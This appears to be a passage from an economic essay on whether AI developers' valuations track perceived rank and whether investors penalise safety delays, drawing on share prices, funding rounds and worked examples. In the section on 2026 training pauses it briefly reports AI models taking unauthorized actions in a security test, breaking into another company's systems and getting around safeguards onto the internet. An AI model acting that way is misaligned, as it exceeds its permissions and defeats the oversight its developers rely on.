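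This supports the proposed difference between OpenAI and Google but doesn't establish its size. Share prices also reflect news about a company's real prospects, so some of the response would have occurred without any financing problem. OpenAI can turn to suppliers as well as ordinary shareholders, and a supplier may help more when other investors provide less. Long contracts also limit how quickly a developer can cut its investment.

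Share prices can affect decisions even when a company doesn't need money. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012), a survey of the theory, describes two reasons. Managers can learn from prices, because traders may know things about customers or competitors that the managers don't. Managers whose pay is linked to the share price may also avoid decisions that would lower it.

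Both reasons have applied to Anthropic since its listing. If its shares fell after it announced a delay, its managers might conclude that traders had noticed a threat from a rival, and shorten the delay. Employees who own shares might also press them to do so. Market pressure could therefore make Anthropic hurry even with $200 billion in the bank. The founders could outvote other shareholders but might still care about the share price.

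The survey also explains why such pressure can be hard to observe. If investors expect a falling price to make the board correct a mistake, they have less reason to sell. Traders who believed Anthropic would abandon any unpopular delay might barely react when it announced one. A steady share price could therefore mean that investors approve of the delay, or that they don't expect it to last.

### Why a headline valuation can mislead

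Private companies usually calculate their valuation by multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares. But the newest shares often carry rights that the others lack. One common right is a liquidation preference, which, if someone buys the company, lets investors take their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

Suppose investors pay Larch, the invented developer, $10 billion for a tenth of its shares, giving it a headline valuation of $100 billion. When Larch is sold, the investors can either take back their $10 billion before other shareholders are paid, or exchange their shares for ordinary ones and receive a tenth of the sale price. Larch is equally likely to sell for $100 billion or $40 billion, and the sale happens soon enough to ignore interest.

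| | Sale for $100 billion | Sale for $40 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New investors, with 10% of the shares | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Everyone else, with 90% of the shares | $90 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| Whole company | $100 billion | $40 billion | $70 billion |

The new investors have paid a fair price, since their shares are worth $10 billion in either case. But Larch as a whole is worth $70 billion on average, so the headline figure is 43% too high. The founders and staff, whose shares seem to be worth $90 billion, can expect only $60 billion.

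*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) uses legal filings to value the different classes of shares in 135 US start-ups with headline valuations above $1 billion. On average, the headline valuations were 48% above the paper's estimates of fair value, and 14 were more than double. By these estimates, 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion. Some recent investors had stronger protections than Larch's. In 15% of the companies they had a guaranteed return if the company listed, and in 30% they ranked ahead of all other investors.

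The 48% depends on the researchers' model of how start-up values change and shouldn't be subtracted mechanically from an AI developer's valuation. A preference matters most when the company might sell for less than investors have put in. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a $965 billion valuation, so its value could have fallen by more than half and still been several times the amount needed to repay the new investors. A preference on that round alone would have added little to the price. It could matter far more for a start-up without revenue that sells a sixth of its shares. Companies usually convert preferred shares into ordinary ones when they list, so this distortion largely disappears on the stock market.

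Special terms can hide a loss of perceived rank. If investors think Larch has fallen behind, it could accept a valuation of $70 billion with no special rights, or keep the $100 billion headline valuation by granting a preference. The preference looks better to customers and future employees, but existing owners still bear the cost. Suppliers can also disguise a weak price by paying more for shares while charging more for chips. Two developers with the same headline valuation may therefore have raised money on very different terms.

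## Whether AI developers' valuations follow their perceived rank

If a developer's perceived rank affects its valuation, investors should pay more for it when its models pull ahead and less when a rival's do. Headline valuations are an imperfect record of what investors pay, but several episodes since 2023 allow a rough test. In each, investors had a reason unrelated to safety to revise their ranking of developers.

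### Google's Bard error and DeepSeek's release

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Journalists reported the mistake on 8 February. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell almost 8% that day, a loss of about $100 billion. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by less than 2%.

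The day before, Microsoft had also given investors reason to worry by presenting a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. A good chatbot could take users away from Google's search engine, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue, so part of the fall probably reflected the threat to advertising revenue rather than lost rank. The shares recovered within about two months. Alphabet was also buying back about $60 billion of its own shares a year, so a lower price let it buy more of them for the same money, and the loop could not get past its first step.

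DeepSeek, a Chinese developer financed by a hedge fund, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had said the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million. The American developers' lead now looked smaller and cheap to overcome. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of about $590 billion in market value, while the Nasdaq fell 3%.

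By then R1 had been available for a week, and DeepSeek had published the cost figure a month earlier. Public attention was the main thing that changed over the preceding weekend, as DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. Investors reacted to public information they had only just noticed, which is a reason to study perceived rank separately from true capability.

The American developers' own fundraising seemed little affected. In early January, Anthropic was reportedly seeking $2 billion at a valuation of $60 billion, and in March it raised $3.5 billion at $61.5 billion. Within days of Nvidia's fall, the press reported that OpenAI was discussing a round at up to $300 billion, almost double its valuation of the previous October, and it raised money at that valuation in March. Cheaper training would hurt a chip seller like Nvidia but might benefit developers that buy chips.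 DeepSeek was also not seeking money from American investors, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens to a developer that falls behind a rival raising funds from the same people.

### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's alarm

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it took first place in the best-known ranking of user preferences. Two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to employees. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and other products so that more staff could work on improving ChatGPT. This response is unusually clear evidence that a developer thought it had lost ground.

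Alphabet's shares rose by more than a tenth in the week after the launch, helped by reports that Meta might buy Google's AI chips. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell about 10% on 25 November, and analysts pointed to competition from Google. Both share prices moved in the direction one would expect if valuations followed perceived rank.

OpenAI had no public share price, but it was valued once before the launch and once after. Employees sold shares at a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, and the company's largest round, announced in February 2026, valued it at $730 billion before the new money, a rise of 46%. Its monthly revenue also doubled, from $1 billion in July 2025 to $2 billion in March 2026. A lower revenue multiple for OpenAI that winter would not have been unusual, since Anthropic's fell from 37 to 27 between September and February even though Anthropic had declared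 no emergency.

Lost rank may still have lowered OpenAI's valuation. Without Gemini 3, investors might have valued it at $900 billion. OpenAI also had time to respond, releasing GPT-5.2 in December before it settled the price. Most of the money came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, which had reasons to support OpenAI that an ordinary fund would not have. But the episode rules out a very strong version of the loop, in which a few months of visible weakness would have cut off OpenAI's funding.

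### Developers that left the race in 2024

Three smaller developers stopped competing at the frontier without failing in the ordinary sense. In each case, a large technology company hired the founders and paid to license the start-up's technology.

| Developer | Last valuation | What happened in 2024 | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | $4 billion (June 2023, reported) | Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff in March | About $650 million |
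| Adept | Over $1 billion (March 2023, reported) | Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team in June | About $330 million |
| Character.AI | $1 billion (March 2023) | Google hired the two founders and some researchers in August | About $2.7 billion |

Adept's case comes closest to fitting the argument that fundraising and perceived rank reinforce each other. The company said that continuing to build its own general models would have required a lot of attention to fundraising, and that it preferred to focus on its product. It had raised about $415 million, far less than the leading developers, and had no large source of revenue.

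Inflection is a less clear example, because less than two weeks before its deal with Microsoft it released a model that it said came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 while using much less compute in training. Its problem was at least as much commercial as technical. About a million people a day used its free chatbot, Pi, but the company had not found a good way to charge them. Investors reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in.

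Character.AI's investors did much better. Google's payment valued their shares at about 2.5 times the price of the last round, even though the company was giving up on training its own large models. Google mainly wanted the founders, including Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A start-up can therefore stop competing for frontier rank and still be worth more than before to a buyer that wants its staff.

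These developers lacked money, revenue and leading models at the same time, so their exits cannot show which shortage mattered most. Nobody outside the companies knows what funding terms they could have obtained as independent companies. Other developers without a leading model, such as Safe Superintelligence, were able to raise capital that year.

### OpenAI's funding round in autumn 2026

OpenAI had a strong claim to technical leadership when it began fundraising talks in September 2026. On 8 September it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In October it released hundreds of lesser results, when even dozens would have been impressive a year earlier. Dina reports that OpenAI believed its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and growing demand for Codex, its programming tool, helped justify a valuation of at least $1.5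 trillion. Over the next two months, the reported price and size of the round both fell.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's funding round | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Investors propose $1.2 trillion; OpenAI reportedly wants at least $1.5 trillion | |
| Late September | Reported target is $30 billion at $1.4 trillion | |
| 6 October | | OpenAI releases 722 mathematics manuscripts; the Nasdaq closes at a record |
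| 8 October | | Press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion, not $70 billion |
| 22 October | Target valuation falls to $1.25 trillion | |
| 26 October | | OpenAI announces a proof of the local smoothing conjecture; Anthropic publishes its S-1 |
| 30 October | Target size falls to about $20 billion | The Nasdaq is 7.8% below its record |
| 6 November | First $11 billion arrives | Some investors value Anthropic's listing at $1.5 trillion, down from $2 trillion |

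OpenAI's final valuation of $1.25 trillion was below the asking price of $1.4 trillion, but slightly above what investors had first proposed and 47% above the March valuation. The reduction from the asking price came just as OpenAI's models were doing things no model had done before, but some of it may be ordinary bargaining.

*OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report, based on documents the newspaper had seen, that OpenAI had pitched a $1.4 trillion valuation and some investors had pushed back. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, disputes that the company ever asked for that figure. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that she said in a television interview that the figure had started with a media report. Friar also confirmed that the $1.25 trillion valuation excludes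 the new money.

The smaller size of the round is harder to attribute to bargaining. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors reduced their commitments as AI stocks fell. Even so, OpenAI had raised $15 billion by 12 November, according to a CNBC figure cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The largest backers were expected to come from the United Arab Emirates, and the deal was to include an option to lease computing capacity there. That option could make the round worth more to OpenAI than its dollar amount suggests.

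### The correction of OpenAI's revenue

The most obvious alternative explanation to rank is the news of 8 October that OpenAI's annualized revenue was lower than previously reported. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the difference came from accounting methods, not lost sales. Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI usually counts only its own share of certain partner sales, which gives revenue of $50 billion. Someone had "grossed up" that figure to $70 billion because investors wanted one they could compare with Anthropic's.

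Both methods comply with US accounting rules. A company chooses between them based on how it sees its role in the sale, including whether it controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service.

Stock-market investors reacted to the report on OpenAI's revenue as if it were new information. The Nasdaq fell 1.25% that day, its largest drop since mid-August. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that some of the largest losses were among OpenAI's suppliers, which depend on OpenAI being able to pay its bills. Oracle fell 5.5% and the cloud company CoreWeave fell 8%.

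The investors negotiating with OpenAI had less reason to be surprised, because the $50 billion figure came from OpenAI's own presentation to them. They also seem not to have simply replaced one revenue figure with the other. The $1.4 trillion valuation was 20 times the $70 billion revenue figure. Applied to $50 billion, that multiple would have given a valuation of $1 trillion. Instead, the valuation fell 11%, to $1.25 trillion, while the revenue figure fell 29%.

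The correction may have done more damage indirectly. It contributed to a fall in AI stocks, which made some investors less willing to fund OpenAI. Such feedback would be reflexive in Soros's sense, but it works by lowering confidence in the whole industry, so it would hurt a leading developer along with the others.

The industry had plenty of other bad news. Alphabet's shares fell 12% on 29 October after its quarterly results, and by 6 November Nvidia's had fallen 21% in a month. An 11% lower valuation for OpenAI looks modest by comparison.

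### Anthropic's price over the same weeks

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it faced the same market. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that some investors had lowered their valuation of Anthropic's planned listing from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, a 25% fall that was more than twice OpenAI's. OpenAI's target was 70% of Anthropic's expected value before the market turned, and 83% by early November.

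The relative price had therefore moved in OpenAI's favour, and so had opinion about the models, which is the best evidence from the autumn that valuations follow rank. Anthropic was still widely seen as the leader, but its third quarter had been weak. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked three of its models in succession, Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

But revenue growth had shifted in the same direction. Anthropic's growth had slowed sharply in the third quarter, while OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue had risen 77% over the same three months. (Friar said on television that the business had grown 70%.) The 77% fits the other figures if it is quarterly growth. Deutscher describes it as growth over a year, but that would put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $28 billion in September 2025, more than the $24 billion it reached six months later.

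The $2 trillion valuation was also only a hope, and no one had paid that price. One Anthropic shareholder reportedly suggested aiming closer to $1 trillion. The research firm New Constructs said the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). These estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, so a 25% change in the most popular one could result from different people talking to reporters.

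Anthropic's shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the listing price of $83. They closed at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows. Banks often price new shares low enough to leave room for a first-day gain, and SpaceX had closed its own first day up 19%. The rise is therefore better evidence of how cautiously the banks priced the offering than of Anthropic's rank.

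### Did investors pay more for the leader's revenue?

Comparing developers' revenue multiples is one way to look for a premium on rank. If investors pay for leadership itself, they should pay more per dollar of revenue for the leading developer than for its rivals.

OpenAI's valuation of $1,250 billion is 25 times its annualized revenue of $50 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is about $67 billion annualized, and its valuation of $1,500 billion at the listing price is about 22 times that. On these figures, the multiple for Anthropic, the apparent leader, was 11% lower than OpenAI's.

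If OpenAI counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does, its revenue would be $70 billion and its valuation would be about 18 times revenue (1,250/70). Anthropic's multiple would then be 25% higher than OpenAI's.

The two figures also cover different periods. The $50 billion for OpenAI is its September revenue times twelve, as KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* shows, whereas Anthropic's $67 billion is an average for the whole quarter. If OpenAI's annualized revenue rose by 77% over the quarter at a steady pace, it was about $34 billion in July, $41 billion in August and $50 billion in September. Using the average of these, $42 billion, raises OpenAI's multiple to 30.

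| How OpenAI's revenue is counted | OpenAI's multiple | Anthropic's multiple | Anthropic compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share of partner sales, September | 25 | 22 | 11% lower |
| Partner sales in full, September | 18 | 22 | 25% higher |
| Own share of partner sales, third-quarter average | 30 | 22 | 25% lower |
| Partner sales in full, third-quarter average | 21 | 22 | 5% higher |

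The last row compares the companies most consistently, though it assumes that partner sales made up the same proportion of OpenAI's revenue all quarter. It shows a 5% premium for Anthropic, but OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation excludes the money from its round, while Anthropic's $1.5 trillion includes the money it raised in its listing. Without that money, Anthropic's multiple is just under 21, slightly below OpenAI's.

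Counting partner sales in full credits OpenAI with $20 billion a year that it never receives, so an investor might prefer to count only what each developer keeps. On that basis, using September revenue for OpenAI, the two multiples would be equal if cloud companies kept about 11% of the revenue Anthropic reports. If they kept more, Anthropic's multiple would be higher.

The date chosen matters as much as the method. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 in the week after the listing (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026) and had reached $112.71 by the morning of 2 December (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain*, 2026). Calculated with third-quarter revenue and a constant share count, the multiple rose from about 20 to 30 in less than two weeks. OpenAI's price was fixed throughout, so the comparison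 could show a premium or a discount depending on the day chosen.

Investors also pay more for each dollar of current revenue when they expect revenue to rise quickly, regardless of who has the best model. Suppose they valued both developers at the same multiple of next year's revenue and expected Anthropic's revenue to double from $67 billion to $134 billion. OpenAI's revenue would then have to rise 124%, from $50 billion to $112 billion, to justify its multiple of 25 on current revenue. That small difference in expected growth would explain the 11% gap without any premium or discount for rank.

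Recent growth supports a difference in OpenAI's favour, but a single quarter is a weak guide. If the reported figures are right, OpenAI's annualized revenue rose about 18% between March and June and 77% in the next three months. Anthropic's growth rate fell by two-thirds from the first of those quarters to the second, so an investor who extrapolated from the spring would have picked the wrong company for the summer.

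### Why these episodes cannot settle the cause

With so few episodes, several explanations fit equally well. Suppose a developer's price falls 11% while technology shares fall 8%. If AI developers' prices usually move 1.4 times as much as the market, the market accounts for the whole fall, with no effect from rank. If they usually move twice as much, the price should have fallen 16%, and something else, perhaps a better model, offset five percentage points of the fall. OpenAI, like other private developers, sets a price only once or twice a year, so nobody knows which ratio applies to it.

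Controlling for revenue does not solve the problem either, because rank may affect valuations through revenue. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company's growth sped up after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June. If customers came because the model was better, and investors then paid more because of the added revenue, rank caused the higher valuation. Comparing developers with equal revenue would miss that effect, but ignoring revenue could credit rank with gains that came from good sales work.

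The difference matters to a developer considering a delay, because customers may take longer to leave than investors take to notice a rival's launch.

Money also affects rank, as a reflexive loop requires. OpenAI raised a record amount in March and had impressive models by September. The March money may have paid for some of that progress, or the investors may have known that the models were coming. If they knew, the valuation moved before the public ranking did, and measuring price jumps on launch days would underestimate how closely valuations follow perceived rank.

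Anthropic's listing makes a better test possible because its shares now have a price every trading day. Researchers could record how the shares move when a rival releases a major model, subtract the movement of the Nasdaq, and average the results. If the shares typically move 5% a day for unrelated reasons, the average over n launches has a margin of error of roughly 2 × 5/√n percentage points. An effect the size of Alphabet's fall after the Bard error would be detectable after two launches, but detecting an effect of 2% would take 25 launches, which means several years of releases.

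The simple model of the loop assumed, for illustration, that a developer loses 5% of its funding for each month it lags. If owners limit dilution, funding falls in proportion to the share price, so four unexpected launches that each put Anthropic a month behind would be enough to detect a loss of that size. Requiring the launches to be unexpected is a serious restriction, because traders follow rumours about new models and will often have adjusted the price already.

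Researchers could also borrow the method of the Dutch grant study, which compared applicants just above and just below a cut-off. Two models with almost equal scores in a preference ranking may finish first and second largely by chance. If the developer in first place regularly got a higher valuation in the following weeks, investors would be paying for the rank itself, since the models are about equally good. Few of these near-ties involve developers that are about to raise money, so daily share prices would again be more useful than funding rounds.

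The most informative records are private. Many funds consider several developers at once, and their internal notes would show how they ranked the models, what they offered each company and whether the offers changed after a launch. Rejected offers matter as much as accepted ones, because a developer that lost its lead might wait rather than accept a low price, and the public record would then show no fall in its valuation. Researchers could compare accepted prices if they had each developer's monthly revenue, calculated the same way, and details of any special rights attached to the shares.

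## Whether investors punish a developer that slows down for safety

A developer that delays a model for safety falls behind deliberately, which nobody thought Google had done when Bard made its mistake. The developer also usually explains the delay. Investors might still value the company less, or they might see the delay as good news.

### How a delay could lower or raise a valuation

Slowing down could lower a developer's valuation because a postponed model earns nothing while rivals keep working. A report summarized by Fudan University opposes a laboratory pausing alone because it would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety goals. Caution can also reduce revenue when a developer limits who may use its best model. Morningstar's analyst advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its most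 capable models.

Announcing a delay could raise a developer's valuation. A developer has little reason to hold back a weak model, so the delay may be a sign that it has a powerful one, which economists call signalling. But a company whose training run has failed can make the same announcement.

Suppose investors think there is a 70% chance that Larch, the invented developer, has a strong model on the way. If it does, there is a 30% chance that Larch will delay it for safety. If it doesn't, there is a 60% chance that Larch will announce a delay and blame safety. After such an announcement, investors should put the chance of a strong model at

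(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 54%,

down from 70%. If outside evaluators could check the reason, a false excuse would be riskier. With a 10% chance of a false excuse instead of 60%, the same announcement would raise the investors' estimate to 88%. A delay is good news only if strong developers are more likely than weak ones to announce it.

Investors may also value a lower risk of a ruinous accident. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reports, so shareholders would bear much of the loss. If a six-week delay pushed back all future profits of a $1.5 trillion company by six weeks, and investors required a return of 10% a year, the delay would cost them about 1.2% of the company's value, or $17 billion. An accident that halved the company's value would cost them $750 billion, so they would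 benefit from the delay if it made such an accident more than about 2.3 percentage points less likely.

That estimate is too high if existing models keep selling during the delay, and too low if customers leave for a rival. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so they have no financial reason to pay more than that to prevent harm to other people. A delay can therefore be worth it for society and still lower the share price.

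A developer loses less by delaying if its rivals slow down too. Delaying may also help with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice after candidates told them this.

### Four earlier cases of restraint

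Anthropic has held back models or training several times, but no one can know how much funding it would have raised if it hadn't.

| When | What Anthropic held back | For how long | Funding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First version of Claude | Over six months | $450 million in May 2023 |
| Spring 2026 | General release of Claude Mythos | Open-ended | $65 billion in May 2026 |
| August 2026 | "Model 2" | No release planned | Stock-market listing in November |
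| Summer 2026 | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Stock-market listing in November |
| 30 November 2026 | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | No new round yet |

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but kept it for internal testing, partly because it did not want to speed up competition between developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers the following March. By then Microsoft had reportedly agreed to put $10 billion into OpenAI, more than 20 times what Anthropic raised that May.

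OpenAI was older and already had Microsoft as a partner, so it would probably have raised more money than Anthropic anyway. But ChatGPT made OpenAI the world's best-known AI developer within weeks, and Anthropic had passed up a chance to become that first by holding Claude back. Few outsiders knew about that decision, so investors could hardly have punished Anthropic for being cautious. If the decision reduced Anthropic's funding, it was by letting a rival win the users and the attention.

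Claude Mythos fits the signalling argument better. In spring 2026 Anthropic offered the model only to selected organizations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Those organizations could test it themselves, so investors did not have to take Anthropic's word for how capable it was. The restriction evidently did not stop investors from funding the Series H in May at two and a half times February's valuation. But annualized revenue had more than tripled between the two rounds, so they could have paid the higher price without considering Mythos.

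In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had no plans to release "Model 2", which seemed more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. This may not have been a safety delay. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell, and its staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data.

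A developer that withholds a model from customers but uses it for research loses some revenue but does not necessarily fall behind technically. The AI analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that if Anthropic did not pause internally while others slowed down, it would probably be the first to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks. An investor who agreed might have paid more for Anthropic after learning about Model 2.

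The training pauses of summer 2026 came after accidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and onto the internet.

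Both companies were preparing to raise very large sums, which makes their pauses more informative than one by a company that needs no money. Neither had trouble finding investors. In mid-September, investors reportedly proposed to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, 41% more than in March. But OpenAI's revenue was growing fast, and it had just solved a famous mathematics problem. They also paused at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. How investors would treat a developer that paused alone remained unclear until November.

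### The delay of 30 November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

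Anthropic was slowing down in other ways too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The release pause could affect revenue more than the postponed training run, because most of Anthropic's sales come from recent models.

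Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened and kept rising. Investors should have sold if they saw all this as lost ground.

| Time | Share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November, listing price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, first close | $97.17 |
| 25 November, close | $82.79 |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 |
| 30 November, first trade after the announcement | $96.63 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |
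| 2 December, first trade | $106.65 |
| 3 December, highest price by early afternoon | $123.18 |

(The closing prices for 25 and 27 November are calculated from the later percentage changes.)

An event study estimates the effect of news by comparing a share's price movement with how it would probably have moved without the news. The difference is called the abnormal return. On 30 November, Anthropic's shares gained 15.9% while the Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The abnormal return is 14.4 percentage points if Anthropic normally moves in line with the index, or 13 points if it normally moves twice as much.

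Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days, too few to show how much their price normally moves in a day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that they closed at $97.17 on the first day, which leaves five daily changes for comparison. The least volatile path that fits the known closing prices is four equal falls of about 4%, followed by a rise of 11%. Even on that path, the standard deviation of the daily changes, a measure of how much they vary, is 6.7%.

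With only five observations, the 95% margin of error is about three times the standard deviation, or 20 points, so the effect of the day's news could have been anything from a 6% fall to a 34% rise. The actual share price varied more than this estimate assumes, falling as low as $73.85 that week, so the range should be wider. In the simple model of the loop, a developer loses 5% of its funding for each month it lags, or 7.5% for a six-week delay. This evidence makes a penalty of that size unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

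### Other explanations for the rise

The shares rose 11% on Friday 27 November, before the announcement, while the Nasdaq gained 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). More than a third of the gain between Wednesday's close and Monday's came that Friday.

Over the weekend, rumours spread in the industry that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan notes that the company had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown. The next day, Anthropic partly confirmed them, according to the news summary in Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*. It said it had found a way to undo one type of encryption, but that this had no practical consequences for the systems that protect data today.

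The rumours make the rise hard to interpret. Traders may have bought because they believed Anthropic had a remarkable model, whatever they thought of the delay. The announcement may also have made the rumours more believable, because a company with a dangerous new capability would have reason to pause and improve its security. Amodei denied that any incident was responsible, but a new capability could still have been the reason. In either case investors would have been paying for perceived rank, as the loop requires. A higher price after a safety delay can therefore be evidence that investors care a great deal about who is ahead.

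The timing within the day raises a similar question. The essay was out before trading began, but the first trade was at $96.63, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026). That was only a third of the day's gain. Traders may have needed time to digest a long essay, or been reacting to something else. Lotz reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay later that Monday, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. If its leading rival was going to slow down too, delaying would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage.

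The rise was also far too large to reflect a considered judgement of a six-week delay. With about 18 billion shares, a gain of $14.57 each added roughly $260 billion to Anthropic's value. If an accident would halve the company's value, the delay would have had to lower the chance of one by more than 30 percentage points to justify that gain through safety alone. Even if the delay cost nothing, most of the gain must have come from other news or from enthusiasm.

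Share prices can move a long way when few shares are available. Anthropic had sold only about 6% of its shares to the public, and by early afternoon on 30 November about an eighth of those had changed hands. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, says Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq-100 could lift the price further, since funds that copy the index must buy the shares at any price. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) cites favourable analysts and the planned launch of futures contracts, but warns that the price could fall when restrictions on insider selling expire.

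The rise did not reverse quickly. The shares opened on 2 December slightly above Monday's close and set a record the next day. By then, US agencies had played down the threat to encryption, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). If excitement about code-breaking had been the only reason for the rise, the shares should have lost some of their gains. But so much else had happened by 3 December that the price was no longer useful evidence about the delay.

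The episode's main weakness as a test of the loop is that Anthropic had already raised its money. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that the total was final by 20 November, ten days before the announcement. It also reports that shares fell over 10% on the second day of trading, when there was no safety delay to explain the drop. A similar fall on 30 November would have made employees poorer and embarrassed the company, but would not have reduced its compute budget.

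A company that feared investors' reaction would have good reason to announce a delay just after a share sale. The timing may also be innocent, since the run had been due to start in November and Anthropic may have decided late. If it had decided before selling the shares, it would probably have had to tell the buyers.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set out the safeguards it would need before building more capable models. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* singles out one binding commitment in the policy, to pause development if the models' capabilities exceeded the company's ability to keep them safe.

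On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that promise. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical blog post, the company replaced it with a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases. Anthropic also recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

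Critics point out that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month. A promise to stop could well worry investors more than a six-week delay, because nobody can say how long the stop would last. Such a pause is especially dangerous for a company that must pay for compute whether or not it trains anything.

But the order of events does not support the idea that investors made dropping the pledge a condition of their investment. Anthropic announced the $30 billion on 12 February, when the pledge was still in force. Investors may have known privately that Anthropic was about to drop it, though no evidence of this has come out. They had also put $13 billion into the company in September 2025 and paid a higher price in every round while the pledge stood. Kaplan attributed the decision to competitors, and Anthropic might have made the same decision with unlimited money.

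Investors did not punish Anthropic for dropping the pledge either. Its valuation rose two and a half times in the next three months, as revenue grew rapidly. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* adds that a public grade of Anthropic's safety commitments fell to 1.7 in October 2025 and stayed there while the company gained more than $900 billion in value. Any premium investors paid for safety was too small to notice beside the effect of revenue growth.

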